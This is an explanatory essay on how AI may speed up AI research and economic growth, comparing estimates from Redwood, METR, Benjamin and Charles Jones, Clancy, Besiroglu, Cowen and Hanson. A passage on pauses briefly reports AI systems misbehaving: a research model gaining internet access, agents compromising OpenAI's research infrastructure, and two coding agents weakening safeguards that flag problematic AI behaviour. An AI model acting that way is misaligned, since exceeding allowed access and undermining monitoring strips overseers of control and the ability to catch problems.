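Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much labor would have to speed up to double Anthropic's overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood interprets this as roughly a 40-fold speed-up of labor and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Greenblatt's formula, in which the exponent on labor is 0.55, gives 2.4 times the progress for a fivefold gain and 7.6 times for a 40-fold gain. For a 40-fold gain to only double progress, the exponent would have to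 be about 0.19.

OpenAI's researchers have given a rough idea of how much they value agents. In a survey, the median respondent would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep them. In Greenblatt's formula, these losses would slow progress about as much as agents would have to speed it up to make the trade worthwhile:

1 / 0.70^0.45 ≈ 1.17

1 / 0.60^0.55 ≈ 1.32

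The survey answers imply that agents make research perhaps 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. The questions were hypothetical, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but these numbers are well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Tadepalli argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and the additional experiments account for part of the speed-up. One could still credit AI with that part, since it made the purchase worthwhile. But the distinction matters to governments because, if Tadepalli is right, limits on research computing would slow AI development even without restrictions on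 the use of agents.

Experiments limit AI research less than they limit medicine. A company can run thousands of AI experiments at the same time if it has enough chips, while a trial of a drug for lung scarring has to follow patients for a year. The limit therefore depends partly on money, electricity and permission to build.

### Stopping work on purpose

Some delays at AI companies are intentional. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and models need a review before staff can use them.

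This pause followed restrictions that began in July, after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. In one week of August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models further because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent that week, but researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory, though it can still reduce the danger from that model.

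More capable AI has created more work for people at the leading laboratories. EconoTimes reports that between January and September, contributions to safety and alignment grew more than those to any other research area OpenAI tracked. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Some of the time that AI saves on coding may go into checking its behavior.

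A pause can make sense even for someone who cares only about progress. If an accident would set research back by ten years, an 11-day pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that accident by more than about 0.3 percentage points (11 / 3,650). Nobody knows whether OpenAI's 11-day pause lowered the risk that much. Still, the delay alone seems a poor reason to call the pause a cultural failure, since it gave the company time to fix a fault.

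Some leaders of the field want broader limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki later proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to be an assistant:

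loss = −average of ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave it a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.1, and a better model would have a lower loss. Companies would not go below each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Loss does not reflect later training, so a company could stay above the limit and still make its models much more capable.

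### Votes against data centers

People outside the companies have also begun to impose limits. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states. Opponents' reasons include utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B.

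Residents can vote against a data center without being conformist or misunderstanding AI, because their town may get noise and higher electricity bills while most of the benefits go to users and shareholders elsewhere. As with the resistance to Fukuyama's water pipes, local people are blocking construction that could benefit many others, but the pipes would bring clean water to the same city that has to put up with the digging.

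The votes will slow AI research only if companies can't build elsewhere. In Greenblatt's formula, 10 percent less computing power for experiments would slow progress by about 5 percent. A better plan might avoid that slowdown, because many of the objections are to problems a developer could pay to fix. If a company covered the rise in residents' bills, supplied its own clean power and reused its water, another vote would show how many people still objected.

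## Forecasts for the whole economy

Faster research inside AI companies makes other people richer only if they can use the results. Economists disagree about how much richer AI will make people. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Forecasts at the other extreme put economic growth at 30 percent a year or more by 2040. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and in less than three years at 30 percent.

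### Why AI researchers could make growth explode

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, which would fit about 90 years of progress into ten. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

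Besiroglu's argument starts with the fact that ideas don't wear out or get crowded. A building has less room for each person as more people move in, but any number of programmers can use the same programming language. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can double its output by copying what it already has. The added workers include researchers, whose new ideas make everyone more productive, so output more than doubles. For much of history, higher output also fed more people, who had more ideas. Today extra output no longer produces many extra people, but it could buy chips that run AI researchers.

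A simple equation shows what this feedback can do. Let *X* be the size of the economy compared with today, and *g* today's growth rate:

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^Φ

Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If Φ is 1, the economy keeps growing at the rate *g*. If Φ is above 1, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)*g*) years. With Φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and all the doublings together take 100 years. Real output can't become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

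Φ can be above 1 even though ideas are getting harder to find. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond, who doubts that growth will explode, describes a calculation by Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. They included the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues had measured, and found that growth would still explode if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 60 percent without any new ideas. New ideas would raise output by another 25 percent, enough to double it (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). Hammond doubts that new ideas would keep contributing that much as the number of AI researchers grew.

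Clancy's main doubt is about the tasks that AI can't do. In a model he uses, inventors have to complete every one of many tasks. If machines do half the tasks and the people who did them retrain for the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many people, so progress doubles. In general, automating a share *a* of the tasks makes progress 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. But if each year machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks and every task comes to need 1 percent more work, the pace stays the same. This could explain why a century of automation did not accelerate growth. The last tasks also matter a great deal in this model, because going from 98 to 99 percent automation doubles the pace, just as going from zero to 50 percent does.

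Besiroglu replied that earlier machines took over small pieces of work and companies had to reorganize around them, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. Clancy listed obstacles that could slow this down, including scarce materials, crops that need a season to grow, professional licenses and audiences who want human performers. Rival advertisers or political parties might also use their AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. Clancy doesn't think any one obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but he expects them to add up.

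### What smarter machines do for a laboratory

Amodei proposed the idea of marginal returns to intelligence without a formula for measuring them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, provides one. He treats research as a set of tasks for people or machines, which include microscopes as well as AI. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. Progress is proportional to a type of average of the output *r* of each task:

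progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and one of them becomes infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Jones assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget optimally between people and machines. If it spends a share *s* on machines, making them 1 percent better speeds up progress by *s* percent. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than staff, so he often uses *s* = 1/3. Making machines 10 percent better then speeds up progress by about 3 percent. This gain shrinks as machines improve, because people's work increasingly limits the rate of progress.

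If the machines become λ times more productive, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

[1 − *s*(1 − λ^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ = −1, *b* is 1/2, and infinitely productive machines make progress (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. With weaker bottlenecks, θ = −1/2, *b* is 1/3 and progress is (2/3)^(−3), or about 3.4, times as fast. The bottleneck formula for a single project would give a speedup of only 1.5 times if machines did a third of the work. Progress speeds up more in Jones's laboratory because it can use the money it saves on machines to hire more people for the slow tasks.

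AI can also take over tasks from people. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes if machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better, θ = −1 | Infinitely better, θ = −1 | 10 times better, θ = −1/2 | Infinitely better, θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 3.0 | 8 |
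| 50% | 4.1 | 9 | 5.5 | 27 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 | 21 | 3,375 |

With the stronger bottlenecks, machines that are ten times better and take over more than half of people's tasks do slightly more for progress than infinitely good machines that take over a quarter. So the range of work AI can do matters more than how well it does it. A country of geniuses in a datacenter could transform mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but have a modest effect on a field that depends on experiments.

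Jones and a colleague estimated θ in hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. They compared people's contributions to teams, which may not show how well AI can make up for a shortage of people. Jones also points out that in a minute a computer can invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is good evidence that bottlenecks are strong when a machine does one narrow task, but weaker evidence about a machine that could also choose the question and interpret the answer.

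Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect human judgment to remain hard for AI to replace for about ten years. Judgment here means the ability to weigh what matters and guess at causes when data are scarce. OpenAI's model arguably showed some of it when it looked for a counterexample to a conjecture that most specialists believed. Agrawal and his coauthors would call a rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent transformational, while Jones reserves "transformative" for a tenfold acceleration. But Jones also shows that a small change in growth has a large effect over time. Living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years at 1.8 percent a year, and almost 50-fold at 2.6 percent.

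### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, who cowrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth, but expects "weak links" to delay most of the gains. Weak links are essential tasks that limit the value of everything else. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made its rubber seals brittle. Weak links also limit the gains from computers. People are not 100 million times as productive as in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks.

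Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at work that makes up a share *s* of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. The two economists use 0.3, which means not very easily. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by about 1 percent. If AI took over all cognitive labor, which they assume is a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19 percent.

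The gains are this small partly because the calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. For example, it assumes that an accountant replaced by AI doesn't take another job. If all the freed workers and equipment could do the remaining work as well as those already doing it, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Share of the economy that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3, freed resources idle | σ = 0.3, reused | σ = 0.5, idle | σ = 0.5, reused |
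|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |

Besiroglu thought output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if a quarter of all tasks remained beyond AI. The formula gives a gain in the lower part of that range if σ = 0.5 and no resources stay idle. If σ = 0.3 and resources do stay idle, output doesn't even double. Much of the disagreement is therefore about σ and whether former accountants can become good nurses and builders, but it is also about speed. A 16-fold gain over 20 years means growth of about 15 percent a year, while over a century it means less than 3 percent.

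History supports the emphasis on how many tasks machines can do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had automated no further tasks, even if the machines they already used had improved as fast as they did. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. In their more cautious calculations, the loss is 57 percent.

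They also simulate the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a version in which AI continues past patterns and output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show another version, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

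Jones does not rule out very fast growth even before 2040. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15 percent a year. Nearly all of this growth comes from AI doing existing work. Faster research adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, because new ideas take time to accumulate and researchers still need physical experiments. The economists assign no probability to the scenario and leave out some of the feedback that could accelerate research.

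Weak links may delay harm less than they delay benefits. An attacker can stop a bank from working by breaking only one essential part of it. Jones therefore warns that the dangers of AI could arrive before most of its benefits.

### Fast science with ordinary growth

The economist Tyler Cowen expects a much smaller change. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reprints the description of a talk in which he estimated that AI will raise annual growth from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent because of "human bottlenecks". That would roughly restore America's postwar pace. After 50 years, the economy would be about 28 percent larger than with 2 percent growth. Cowen still expects AI to change jobs and status radically.

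Growth of 2.5 percent is 1.25 times as fast as growth of 2 percent. Benjamin Jones's model gives almost the same speedup, 1.27, if AI becomes ten times better at half of the tasks machines already do and takes over no tasks from people (θ = −1, *s* = 1/3). Cowen's figure is therefore reasonable if AI remains a research tool. If AI replaces many researchers, growth would stay that low only if obstacles outside the laboratory blocked most of the resulting progress.

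Hammond expects AI to greatly accelerate science, but he can't imagine the world economy growing 30 percent a year for long. He argues that a discovery raises living standards only once, because nobody can cure the same disease twice. People also have limited time to consume things. If a pizzeria becomes extremely productive, its customers eventually want something else, and better ways to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. As goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on services they want a human to provide.

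He also thinks institutions would break under such growth, much as a passenger could survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600 in the same time. China's growth of 10 percent a year is a poor precedent because China could copy technology and methods from richer countries.

The argument about consumption is weaker than the one about institutions. People who have enough food may still want decades more of healthy life, and companies and governments can spend huge sums on power plants, laboratories and spacecraft. Hammond replies that sending robots to Mars does little for most people's living standards. That may be true, but the spending would still add to GDP. His argument is a better reason to think that GDP might become a poor measure of welfare than to think that its rapid growth would end.

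### Competition from firms run by AI

Cowen's bottlenecks are people, so a company with fewer people in charge might avoid many of these bottlenecks and take customers from slower rivals. Besiroglu argues that the possible gains from AI are so large that people will have a strong incentive to remove or evade any obstacles. He also expects investors to fund the automation of tasks that delay all the others, since those tasks will be the most expensive.

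Suppose AI-run firms start with 1 percent of the economy and grow 30 percent a year, while all other firms grow 2 percent. After ten years, the AI-run firms would make up about 10 percent of the economy, and the whole economy would be growing almost 5 percent a year. After 20 years, they would make up more than half, and growth would be about 18 percent. This would happen even if the other firms refused to change for the whole period.

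This works only if customers can buy a substitute for what the slow firms sell. If AI-run firms produce unlimited software and legal advice, but people still need homes that ordinary builders put up at the usual speed, software and advice will become cheap and spending will shift to homes. Clancy makes the general point that fast-growing sectors can end up as a tiny part of GDP. Competition can remove a bottleneck inside an industry, but the whole economy speeds up only if fast firms also enter the slow industries, and some of those, such as housing and medicine, require permission to enter. Clancy adds that businesses have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive work, yet growth did not speed up.

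### Hurricane forecasters and school pupils

Two recent cases suggest what makes people adopt AI quickly. Hurricane forecasters soon took up AI models. With every storm, they learn within days whether a model was right and how it compared with others. AI models also fit easily into their work because forecasters were already consulting several computer models. They can keep using the older ones while they learn how far to trust a new one, which matters because one badly wrong forecast could lead to many deaths.

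Pupils in a Tennessee trial, on the other hand, seldom used an AI tutor, even though they could do so without anyone changing a law or building anything. Asking the tutor for help means more work now for a benefit that may not show up until a test months later, while a forecaster gets a better answer with little extra effort.

A more intelligent AI tutor might overcome a human bottleneck by noticing when a pupil is stuck and offering help before the pupil asks. But a task isn't automated just because software can do it. If a tutor could double how much its users learn but only a tenth of pupils used it, average learning would rise by 10 percent. Doubling the number of users would then help as much as doubling the benefit to each user.

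### Could innovation stop for centuries?

Robin Hanson expects a much worse future than Cowen does. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that falling birth rates will shrink the world economy and nearly halt innovation for several centuries, starting in about 40 years. The population would eventually grow again through communities such as the Amish, which have many children and keep their distance from the surrounding culture, but these communities would probably discard many modern values and inventions.

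The growth theory behind predictions of an explosion also supports part of this forecast. If Φ is below 1, the long-run growth of income per person in Jones and Tonetti's model is

Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. With Φ = 2/3, a population that grows 1 percent a year supports income growth of 2 percent, and a constant population eventually supports none. The theory therefore predicts stagnation if only people can do research and there are no longer more of them. It predicts an explosion if companies can manufacture researchers and the feedback is strong enough.

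Hanson blames the low birth rates on a wider problem he calls cultural drift. In Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that until a few centuries ago there were many different cultures, they changed slowly, and harmful customs tended to die out with the groups that followed them. Competition still removes bad business practices, he says, but customs in love, parenting and government now change quickly with little to correct them. One reader objected that Hanson never explains what "adaptive" means for a culture, and that older cultures can't have been very adaptive if modern culture replaced them. Hanson could answer that a culture can win converts for a century and still die out if the converts have too few children.

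He allows only an "off chance" that human-level AI will arrive before the pause. That seems too pessimistic now that AI has solved famous mathematical problems and does a growing share of AI research. AI might not have to match people at everything. American research effort has grown about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. If the number of researchers instead fell 1 percent a year, then after 40 years AI would have to make each of them about eight times as productive to keep effort growing at the old rate. In Benjamin Jones's model, a speedup of that size is possible if extremely capable AI takes over about half of research tasks.

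AI could thus prevent the pause in innovation without raising birth rates or correcting cultural drift. Hanson thinks it might correct the drift too, because competition from very cheap AI workers would put human customs under strong pressure again. This would be unpleasant, since he also expects human wages to fall below what people need to live on once AI can replace nearly all labor. Parents would then need income from investments or the government to raise children.
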